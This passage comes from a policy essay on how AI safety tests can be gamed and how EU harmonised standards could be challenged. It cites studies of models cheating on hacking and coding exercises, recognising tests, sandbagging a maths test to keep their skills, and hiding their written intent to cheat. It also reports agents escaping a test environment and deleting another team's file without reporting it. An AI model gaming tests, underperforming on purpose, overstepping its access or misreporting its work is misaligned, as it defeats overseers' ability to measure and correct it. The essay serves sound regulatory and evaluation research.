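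Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% of the time honestly, so cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes. In terms of the model used earlier, *S* is 41.5, *T* is 26.1 and *G* is 15.4. Earlier audits of similar exercises found far less cheating. NIST, for example, detected it in 0.3% of the logs it examined. Differences in the models, their internet access and how hard the auditors looked may explain part of the gap.

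Firm instructions reduced the cheating without ending it. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them cheated, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's (2026) *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

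For a regulator, the effect of cheating depends on what the test measures. A model that cheats on a test of hacking skill looks more dangerous than it is, so a rule that blocks dangerous models would err on the side of caution. But cheating on a reliability test would make an unreliable model look fit for sale.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models longer tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the shortcut, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes a small experiment in which four models, given an impossible programming task, often cheated even when the instructions prohibited it. These models, however, often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. A regulator trying to determine whether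 a model "meant" to cheat may therefore reach an answer that depends mostly on the task.

Closing the obvious loopholes in Thaman's tests cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. People drafting a standard can do the same if they find the loopholes before the models do, but no drafting committee would have foreseen the shortcut that a group of OpenAI agents took in July 2026. While looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, the agents broke out of the test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

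### The spread between models

Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

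| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could be level with the leaders or with Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for margins of error to explain. Differences between companies don't fully explain it either, since Google has entries at 8.0% and 62.8%.

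An average can also hide where a model cheats. A model that cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23 would score 8%, the same as one that cheated 8% of the time in each scenario. The first model would be much easier to fix, but much more dangerous to someone whose work resembled those two scenarios.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so contamination is unlikely to explain the low scores. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Even with private items, a model could behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

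### Recognising the test

A model can use evaluation awareness to earn a good score, without behaving any better in ordinary use, only if it can tell tests from ordinary use and acts on the difference. Researchers have much better evidence that models can tell the difference than that they act on it.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) summarises these results and builds on them.

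*EvalDetectBench* also found that, with that method, one set of questions doesn't suit all models and the results depend on which model produced the transcript. A judge that seems to be spotting a test might therefore be reacting to a familiar writing style. The figures of 0.83 and 0.95 are probably best read as evidence that models can often recognize a test, rather than as precise measurements.

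Another approach is to look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of each of six openly available models. The probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. These results come from the best layer of each network, which inflates them slightly, but the signal appeared in models from four different families.

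Some models write that they think they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts in one automated audit, according to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. Counts like this give a lower bound on how often models suspect a test. *EvalDetectBench* explains that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, though they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware, and that a model that does reason in writing may leave its suspicion out.

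To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal signals associated with being in a test. The model misbehaved more in some cases, although Anthropic still judged it better behaved than its predecessors. The same month, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Special training had cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But when the researchers altered what the model's reasoning contained about being tested, awareness reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. They couldn't rule out that part of the fall came from o3 recognising the tests.

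These experiments show that awareness can inflate a safety score in the models tested, but not that it always does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that a model can internally distinguish tests from real use without changing its behavior, and vice versa. A model may register that a prompt looks artificial and still answer as it otherwise would. Or it may react to a superficial feature of the wording without any general notion of a test.

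The same paper measures the effect on behaviour with a "safety validity gap":

*SVG* = |*S*₁ − *S*₂|

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are a model's safety scores in two contexts with the same meaning, one of which looks more like a test. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in the test-like version and 88% in the other, the gap is 7 points. Harmless requests serve as a check on the method, since the gap there should be close to zero. The formula drops the sign, so someone has to look at the scores themselves to see whether the model was safer in the test or in use.

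It is difficult to create two contexts that truly mean the same thing. One of the paper's comparisons sets real requests against hypothetical ones, and a model could reasonably treat those differently, as a chemist might when a novelist asks about poison. That would be an innocent cause of a score gap. Others include longer conversations in real use, a broken tool, and ordinary users asking harder questions than the testers did.

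### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags a test for dangerous skills does badly on purpose, so its score falls but it keeps the skills. In December 2024, Apollo Research (Meinke and colleagues) gave several models an arithmetic test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when it had reason to do well, but only 34% when documents in the test environment indicated that a high score would lead the developers to remove its mathematical skills.

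The researchers had explicitly given the model the motive, so the result shows that a model can sandbag and will do so under some conditions. It is weak evidence of how often models sandbag in ordinary safety tests. Lower-than-expected scores usually have more ordinary causes, such as poor instructions, too little time, or broken tools that the testers didn't notice. A regulator can't tell from the score alone whether a model is hiding a skill, lacks it, or would show it under better testing.

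Sandbagging also reverses some of the usual safeguards. On most tests, publishing the best of many results makes a model look safer. On a test for dangerous skills, the highest score is the most informative because it shows what the model can do, so a developer who wanted an easy clearance would publish the lowest.

### Why nobody need have intended it

A model, unlike Volkswagen's software, can learn to cheat through ordinary training. Many developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards the attempts that pass. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so if a shortcut passes the check, training reinforces it along with the honest solutions. NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

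An investigator looking into a car maker's cheat can hope to find the people who designed it, a file and probably some incriminating emails. When an AI model learns to cheat during training, the behavior is spread across billions of parameters, and the developer may be as surprised by it as the regulator. Checking the company's intentions would therefore catch a manager who ordered contaminated training data, but would miss a model that had learned during training to fool the grader.

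*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* presents evidence that models trained to cheat on mostly harmless made-up tasks also cheat on new kinds of task. Cheating can also spread between models without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A laboratory could therefore spread cheating by letting agents share a record of past attempts.

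Developers can retrain a model that fails the test until it passes, and sometimes this makes the model honest. But because the test penalises only the cheating it detects, retraining can also reward cheating that it misses. This happened in 2025 when OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out and went on cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly reports that some models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was difficult to reach. Thaman interprets this to mean that safety training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains manageable.

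Some evidence is more hopeful. Anthropic's rate on Gray Swan's private scenarios fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and the company couldn't have trained on the scenarios because it didn't have them. It is harder to say whether Opus 5.5 has become more honest or better at noticing tests. If Anthropic had trained the model directly on a published, codified version of the same scenarios, even the fall would be difficult to interpret.

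## How to show that a test has stopped working

A regulator who wants to revise or withdraw a codified test needs evidence that products can pass it without having the property it is meant to measure. High scores alone don't show this, because the products may have that property.

An investigator can compare test results with the model's behaviour in use, vary test conditions that should not affect the result, score the same model on new items of equal difficulty, or inspect the model and its training data. These methods require different kinds of access, and each can produce a result that looks like gaming when there was none.

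### Comparing the test with use

The most direct evidence that a test has stopped working is how the product behaves in use. For cars, this meant measuring emissions on the road. For an AI model, the investigator needs a consistent way to grade real conversations and records of those conversations, which normally only the developer has.

A model's failure rate on a safety test will rarely match its failure rate in use, even if the test is sound. The test consists mostly of dangerous requests, which are rare in use, so a model that fails 2% of the test might misbehave in one ordinary conversation in 10,000. It is more useful to check whether a model that scores better than its predecessor on the test also misbehaves less in use.

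Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases to check how well tests at OpenAI predicted changes in misbehaviour. One of the company's regular tests consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of some misbehaviour in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time by taking the openings of real conversations with the previous model and having the new model write the next reply. The comparison covers only categories of forbidden content, and difficult prompts are better suited to finding weak spots than to predicting rates. Still, a regulator who took a better score on the regular test as proof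 of a safer product would often have been wrong.

A gap between predicted and observed rates doesn't prove gaming, though. Williams and colleagues also predicted how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, or 21 times as many. They attributed most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live product. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, so the weeks chosen for the comparison can create or hide a gap.

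Outsiders can make a rougher comparison. The researchers' predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. That accuracy is probably enough to justify asking a developer for its records, but not to overturn a test.

### Changing what should not matter

An investigator who can only send questions to a model can still change the wording, order or language of those questions. If the model has the property the test is meant to measure, its score should barely change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends running safety tests in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and with and without the software that normally surrounds the model.

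Rewording a test's questions can expose memorised answers. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked how well this works on small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on known material. Models trained on the test itself scored higher on the original wording than on a paraphrase, and this gap was 18.7 percentage points larger than an untouched model's. Two models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no such advantage.

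The method can raise false alarms and miss real cheating. On one of the four benchmarks, models that had not trained on the test still lost about 21 points on the paraphrases, because the rewording had made the questions harder. Without those models for comparison, an investigator would have concluded that every model had cheated. It also missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, which a developer who expects this method could easily do.

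The grading rule can matter more than the questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected answers from 13 models to five sets of harmful requests, then graded every answer by each of the five benchmarks' rules. For one set of requests, the same answers came out anywhere from 12% to 97% unsafe:

| Grading rule | What counts as unsafe | Answers graded unsafe |
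|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer, not a refusal | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance against policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

These rules define harm differently, so the spread is not just measurement error. But because the results depend on the rule, grading the answers by a new one doesn't show that the old test failed, and a standard that lets developers choose the rule gives them a lot of influence over their results. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every rule, while one model adapted for finance moved across nine places out of 13.

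A test can also miss failures if it tries each prompt too few times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,694 safety prompts and two small models. Of the prompts that caused no failure in five tries, 16.0% caused at least one in 150 tries for one model, and 3.8% did for the other. The average failure rate hardly changed, so the models weren't behaving any worse; the extra tries caught rare failures. Even if nobody games it, a test that asks each question once can pass a model that will give a dangerous answer to anyone who asks enough times.

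### Scoring fresh items of equal difficulty

If a model passes only because of something specific to the published items, it should do worse on new ones that are equally hard. To check this, the investigator needs access to the model and a supply of good items that no developer has seen.

Here is an invented example. A standard allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 2% of requests. A model gives 10 harmful answers to the 1,000 published requests, which is 1%, and passes. An investigator then tries 1,000 fresh requests and gets 40 harmful answers, or 4%. The difference is 3 percentage points, and its standard error is

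√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96/1,000) ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

The regulator should also compare the fresh result with the limit, because a model with 5 harmful answers on the published items and 15 on the fresh ones would have done significantly worse on the fresh items but still met the pass mark. Here, the 95% interval for the fresh result runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%, entirely above the limit, so the pass does not generalise to equally hard requests.

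None of this shows intent, because the same results of 10 and 40 could come from deliberate or accidental contamination, a lucky pick from 30 variants, or a model that had learned to recognise the published requests.

With only 100 requests in each set, the same percentages would give an interval of about −1.3 to 7.3 points. That interval includes zero, so the developer could reasonably attribute the difference to chance.

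The developer's better defence is that the fresh requests were harder. To check, the investigator can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the test came out. Suppose it gives 50 harmful answers on the published set and 55 on the fresh one. The fresh set then looks half a point harder, which leaves 2.5 points of the gap unexplained. But the older model's results are uncertain too, so the interval widens to roughly 0.1 to 4.9 points. That still excludes zero, so the investigator's case holds, but only narrowly.

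Published and secret items are easier to match in difficulty before publication. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety test, run by the AI engineering consortium MLCommons, that has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential official prompts of the same kind. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the test and monitor for signs of overfitting. If a drafting committee wrote all its items together and drew lots to decide which to publish, nobody could plausibly claim later that the secret ones were harder by design.

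### What fresh-item studies have found

The best-known early study, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), tested models on GSM1k, a new set of problems written to match a popular published set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Those models are now obsolete, and school arithmetic is no longer a serious test.

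In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade (2026) rewrote a 2024 set of harmful requests and had the same AI judge grade 14 models on both versions. A score of 1 means that a model always refused. In English, the average score was 0.06 lower on the rewritten version. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed about level, at 0.90 and 0.91.

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 may have adapted to the old requests. But the new ones weren't equally difficult. Naphade made them more realistic and added an appeal to authority to half of them, and some models may just be worse at resisting that trick. (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 both times because a filter blocked every request before the model received it. Their scores are about the filter.)

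Coding tests have the same problem. Leading AI agents had scored over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports far lower scores on recent bugs, with 22.96% on bugs from the projects in the older test and 18.89% on bugs from other projects. Familiarity with a project might explain the four-point gap between those two figures, but not why agents did so badly on new bugs from familiar projects. Either the agents had memorised particular fixes, or the new bugs were harder. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, a newer test contains different tasks, so a lower score on it doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation.

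Selection can also make a score fall. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model seemed to improve after its first round of training, but on a fresh exam of 2,340 items the gain was 0.4 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The apparent gain came largely from how the researchers had selected the original items. Extreme results that are partly due to luck tend to be less extreme the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. A regulator who retests only the models that narrowly passed should therefore expect some to fail even if nobody gamed the test.

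In the most reassuring study, Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original questions and on paraphrases and got almost the same order. The order also changed little on newly written questions. They conclude that contamination raises scores but rarely changes which model is better. However, the models are more than two years old, and the method can't detect contamination that all of them share. Even if the conclusion holds today, it helps a buyer who compares models more than a regulator who sets a pass mark. If contamination adds five points to every score, the ranking stays the same, but some models that should have failed pass.

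Fresh items also do little to counter evaluation awareness, because they still look like a test. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass both the published set and the fresh one. Revealing the problem would require comparing the model's test results with its behaviour in real use, or inspecting the model itself.

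### Inspecting the model or its training data

If the training data is open, an investigator can search it for the test's questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, the academic exam mentioned earlier, were contaminated in one large public collection of web text. A model trained on that collection could have learned the answers, but this doesn't show that it did. Most leading developers keep their data secret, so outsiders have to work from the model's answers.

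*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect whether a model has seen a coding task in training. The method gives the model the beginning of a distinctive piece of code from a software project and checks whether the model can complete it exactly. If the model succeeds often enough, the project was probably in its training data. The method then checks whether the public version of the project already contained the fix when the model's training ended. On models with known training data, it separated seen from unseen tasks well, with an AUROC of around 0.9.

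On SWE-bench Verified, the method marked about two-thirds of the tasks as probably seen by most of the leading entries. Without those tasks, the top entry's score fell only from 78.8% to 74.7%. The relative drop was 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for those from 2025, so the newer models did nearly as well on tasks they probably hadn't seen. Drops were larger on harder tasks, but only 25 of those remained for most entries, so a few unusually difficult ones could account for much of the difference.

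With the developer's cooperation, an inspector can also search the real training data, read the company's records, or alter the model's internal signals as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Only the records are likely to show what anyone intended. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists what a contamination audit should record, including the access it assumed, how the auditors calibrated their method, its false alarm rate, and how long after the test's release the model's training ended.

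### How OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created 18 months earlier. The test had no legal effect, but it had a safety role. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks unaided as a key part of one risk level in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the test's tasks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some automatic checks required details that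 the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others tested for features that the task had not requested.

OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole test is probably much lower than the 59.4% found in the audit. But the audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the test. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, which left little room above 80.9%.

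OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement. Google's model did it from a task's identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked hints, OpenAI used a second AI judge to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. It published examples but didn't report how many tasks were contaminated or estimate how many points they were worth.

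The flawed checks and the models' exposure to the test made each other worse. If a check demands a function name that the task doesn't mention, a good programmer fails and a model that remembers the original fix passes. Even so, the flawed checks were the stronger reason to stop using the test. OpenAI's claim that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test is hard to square with the 5.2% drop that Wu and colleagues found, although their entries predate the three models that OpenAI questioned.

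OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It later audited that test too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. A company can retract a recommendation with a blog post, but a regulator that had written SWE-Bench Pro into law would have had to start the whole revision process again.

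Faulty tests or grading can hide much of a model's skill. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 apparent failures on three physics tests and found that 148 were due to errors in the test or its grading. After corrections, average scores rose by 46 percentage points. In a test for dangerous skills, errors like these would make a dangerous model look harmless.

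### What saturation shows

A test on which all the leading models score about the same invites suspicion. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and called one saturated when its top models were statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone had reached. They measured this with an index,

*I* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/*SE*

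Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and *SE* is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as they separate. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated.

That count depends on how the researchers set the sample size. Because a few benchmarks were enormous, they used the square root of the number of items as the sample size when they calculated the standard error. A test with 1,000 items therefore counts as if it had about 32. If the top model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 items, it would be almost zero. Benchmarks kept roughly the same order under either choice, but fewer than a fifth of them stayed in the same category.

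Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated. Keeping the items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation is a good reason to run a fresh-item study, but it can't replace one.

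### Withdrawing a sound test and keeping a broken one

If a regulator withdraws a sound test, honest developers lose the benefit of their work, and products may go on sale with no agreed check. Keeping a broken test lets unsafe products continue to pass and puts developers who spend money on real safety at a disadvantage to those who spend it on test preparation.

How much evidence the regulator needs depends on which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the probability that the test is broken, *K* the cost of keeping a broken test and *W* the cost of withdrawing a sound one. Withdrawal is the better choice when *pK* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or

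*p* > *W*/(*W* + *K*)

If keeping a broken test would do as much harm as acting against a sound one, the regulator should act once the test is more likely broken than not. If keeping a broken test would do four times as much harm, a 20% chance that it is broken is enough. Nobody will know these harms precisely, but comparing them helps explain why different remedies need different standards of proof. Starting to revise a sound test does little harm, so one good study using fresh test items should be enough to justify a revision. Withdrawing a sound test immediately does much more harm, especially when the replacement might be as bad as SWE-Bench Pro, so it needs stronger evidence.

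If investigators run fresh-item studies on 100 sound tests and use 95% intervals, two or three will appear gamed by chance. An investigator who tries several grading rules and reports the most damaging one will produce many more false alarms. Repeating the study with another set of items is an easy way to guard against them. Investigators can also fix the method in advance, as Williams and colleagues did when they registered their hypotheses and froze their main predictions before looking at the results.

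### Who should have to prove it

The presumption of conformity already puts the burden of proof on an authority that doubts a product. Critics of the test itself should arguably carry a similar burden, since a rival could commission unusually hard items to damage a competitor. If any poor result could suspend a test, developers would have little reason to follow the standard.

The developer holds most of the evidence. An outsider can reword questions and write new ones, but can't see the training data or the records of use. If critics have to prove contamination or intent, a developer can protect a broken test by withholding that evidence.

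It would be fairer to divide the burden of proof. A critic would have to show that a model which passed the test now falls below the pass mark on enough new items, graded by the standard's own rule. The developer would then have to explain the gap, for example by showing that older models also scored lower on the new items or that the model behaves well in use. If the developer couldn't explain it, or wouldn't open its records, the regulator could treat the test as unreliable without deciding whether anyone had cheated. A fine or an accusation of fraud should still require proof of what the developer did.

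This division works only if both sides know beforehand what counts as evidence. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that standards bodies set minimum requirements, such as properly calibrated AI judges and a recorded version of every test procedure. A committee could add the number of fresh items and the size of the gap that would trigger a review. Developers would find it harder to dismiss a bad result if they had accepted those numbers before anyone knew whose model would fail.

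## The formal objection procedure for EU standards

Only the Commission can remove a cited test's legal effect, even when a regulator has good evidence that the test has stopped working. The formal way to make the Commission decide is an objection under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012. The article sets no deadline, and governments have waited years for a decision.

### From objection to decision

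Only a member state or the European Parliament can object, so a researcher, consumer group or rival developer who finds a flaw has to persuade one of them to do it. National regulators also have to go through their governments. In the phone case, ANFR made the measurements, but another part of the French state, the Direction générale des entreprises, took them to the Commission on the government's behalf, according to ANFR's *Dossier de presse* (2017).

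The objector must supply "a detailed explanation", which Article 11 doesn't define. France's 2020 objection to the phone standard was a two-page note with a scientific opinion attached.

The Commission then consults the committee of national representatives attached to the law in question, or other experts if there is no such committee. It must also notify standards bodies and interest groups before it decides, and since July 2016 it has given them four weeks to comment. Its options depend on whether it has already cited the standard:

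| | Before citation | After citation |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission can decide | Cite, cite with a restriction, or refuse | Keep the citation, keep it with a restriction, or withdraw it |
| Committee procedure | Advisory | Examination |
| Presumption of conformity in the meantime | None | Continues |

In the advisory procedure, national representatives give an opinion that the Commission must consider but can override. In the examination procedure, a qualified majority of member states can block the decision. If enough governments want to keep a test, they can therefore stop the Commission from withdrawing it, although they couldn't have forced the Commission to cite it.

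The Commission tells the standards body its decision and, "if necessary", asks for a revision. It can restrict or withdraw a citation without a replacement ready.

The last row of the table probably matters most. Article 11 gives the Commission no power to suspend the presumption while it considers an objection, so delay after citation helps the makers who rely on the test, whereas delay before citation hurts them. The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), its internal checklist for citing a standard, includes a question about whether anyone has objected or might object to the standard or to another one it relies on. A government that objects before citation can therefore hold up a standard, and perhaps others that rely on it.

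Developers have little reason to prepare for a test before it has legal effect, so most evidence of gaming appears only afterwards. A government that objects earlier can only predict that developers will game the test.

### Whether the Commission can start the procedure itself

Older product laws allowed the Commission to object. Article 14 of the Toy Safety Directive, for example, opens the formal objection procedure to "a Member State or the Commission". RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards* reported that the Commission had challenged 11 standards for medical devices and diagnostic tests, including the one on risk management.

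Article 11 doesn't list the Commission among those who can object, and the AI Act has no clause like the one for toys. As worded, the rules therefore don't let the Commission open an objection to a cited AI standard. The Commission's checklist is a little less definite, describing objections after citation as "more for the Member States and the European Parliament".

The Commission can still refuse or restrict a citation at the outset on its own, and it can ask for a revision at any time. When the revised text arrives, it can cite the new version and withdraw the old citation under its ordinary powers, as it did for the phone standard in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/2669* (2023) and again in September 2026. But it seems unable to withdraw a bad test that has no replacement unless someone has objected. It could presumably encourage a sympathetic government to object, and a national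 ban on a product can also lead it to examine the standard the product follows.

### What an objection has to argue

The only ground for a formal objection is that the standard "does not entirely satisfy" the legal requirements "which it aims to cover." Gaming is not itself a ground, so a government that wrote only that "developers are training on the questions" would not have given a ground for objection.

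A formal objection would have to start from a legal requirement. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The argument would be that a system can follow every clause of the standard and still lack that robustness, because the standard tests it only on a fixed public list of questions. An advantage of this argument is that nobody needs to prove what any developer intended.

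The standard must also claim to cover the requirement. Harmonised standards should state which legal requirements they support, and the presumption covers only those. If a standard leaves out robustness, there are no grounds for objecting on that point, but passing the test also gives no presumption of robustness.

A formal objection is weakest when it relies on a developer having broken the standard's own rules, even though this is the worst kind of cheating. If the standard forbids training on the test items and a developer does it anyway, the standards committee can answer that the developer didn't apply the standard, so the remedy is enforcement. If the standard has no rule on training data, the developer has complied with it and the fault lies in the text. A government would therefore have a stronger case if it cited products whose developers gamed the test without breaking the standard,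 or a rule against gaming that no laboratory could check.

However, people can game any fixed test to some extent, and if that were enough for an objection to succeed, no test would survive. The word "entirely" helps the objector, since a single bad clause is enough, but under the Commission's checklist a standard has to satisfy the law "sufficiently", and citation does not require absolute certainty. The objector therefore needs to show how big the problem is. The best evidence would be products that passed the test and then scored well below its pass mark on new items of equal difficulty.

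Under the checklist, officials should also judge a standard against the generally acknowledged "state of the art". The checklist was written for deciding whether to cite a standard, but the heading of the state-of-the-art step also refers to Article 11. A government could use this criterion against an ageing AI test by arguing that testers now routinely use unpublished items, or check for evaluation awareness, and that the standard requires neither.

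### The phone standard: two objections in six years

In October 2013 the Commission cited EN 50566:2013, the version that let phone makers measure trunk exposure from up to 25 mm away. According to ANFR, makers didn't have to state their chosen distance in the documents that came with the phone, so a customer might not know that a phone met the limit only when held 15 mm from the body.

ANFR had begun measuring phones closer to the body in 2012 because it wanted the standard changed. The figures below come from ANFR's press file and from ANSES's *Possible health effects associated with high specific absorption rate values* (2019).

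| Distance from the trunk | Measurements | Median (W/kg) | Highest (W/kg) | Above the 2 W/kg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's choice, mostly 15 mm | 227 | Usually below 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 5 mm | 137 | 1.32 | 3.65 | 18 (13%) |
| Contact | 272 | 2.9 | 7.42 | 206 (76%) |

(ANSES puts the number of phones in the first row at 280, but also reports that none exceeded the limit.) Exposure falls so quickly with distance that a reading at contact is typically about twice the reading at 5 mm. Whether most phones passed therefore depended on a few millimetres of distance.

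ANFR could not remove a phone on the basis of the two lower rows, but those rows were excellent evidence against the standard. In July 2014, France lodged an objection arguing that the test should take better account of how people use phones and other portable devices. France did not accuse anyone of gaming the test.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/537* (2016) agreed with France. It found that the standard failed to meet the law's safety requirements, and then kept it in force with a warning attached. For trunk measurements, makers could use a distance "of not more than a few millimetres", and for limbs none at all. The standard had been conferring the presumption for two and a half years by then, so the real alternative to the warning was withdrawal. (Strictly speaking, this wasn't an Article 11 case, because the radio directive of 1999 had its own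 objection procedure.)

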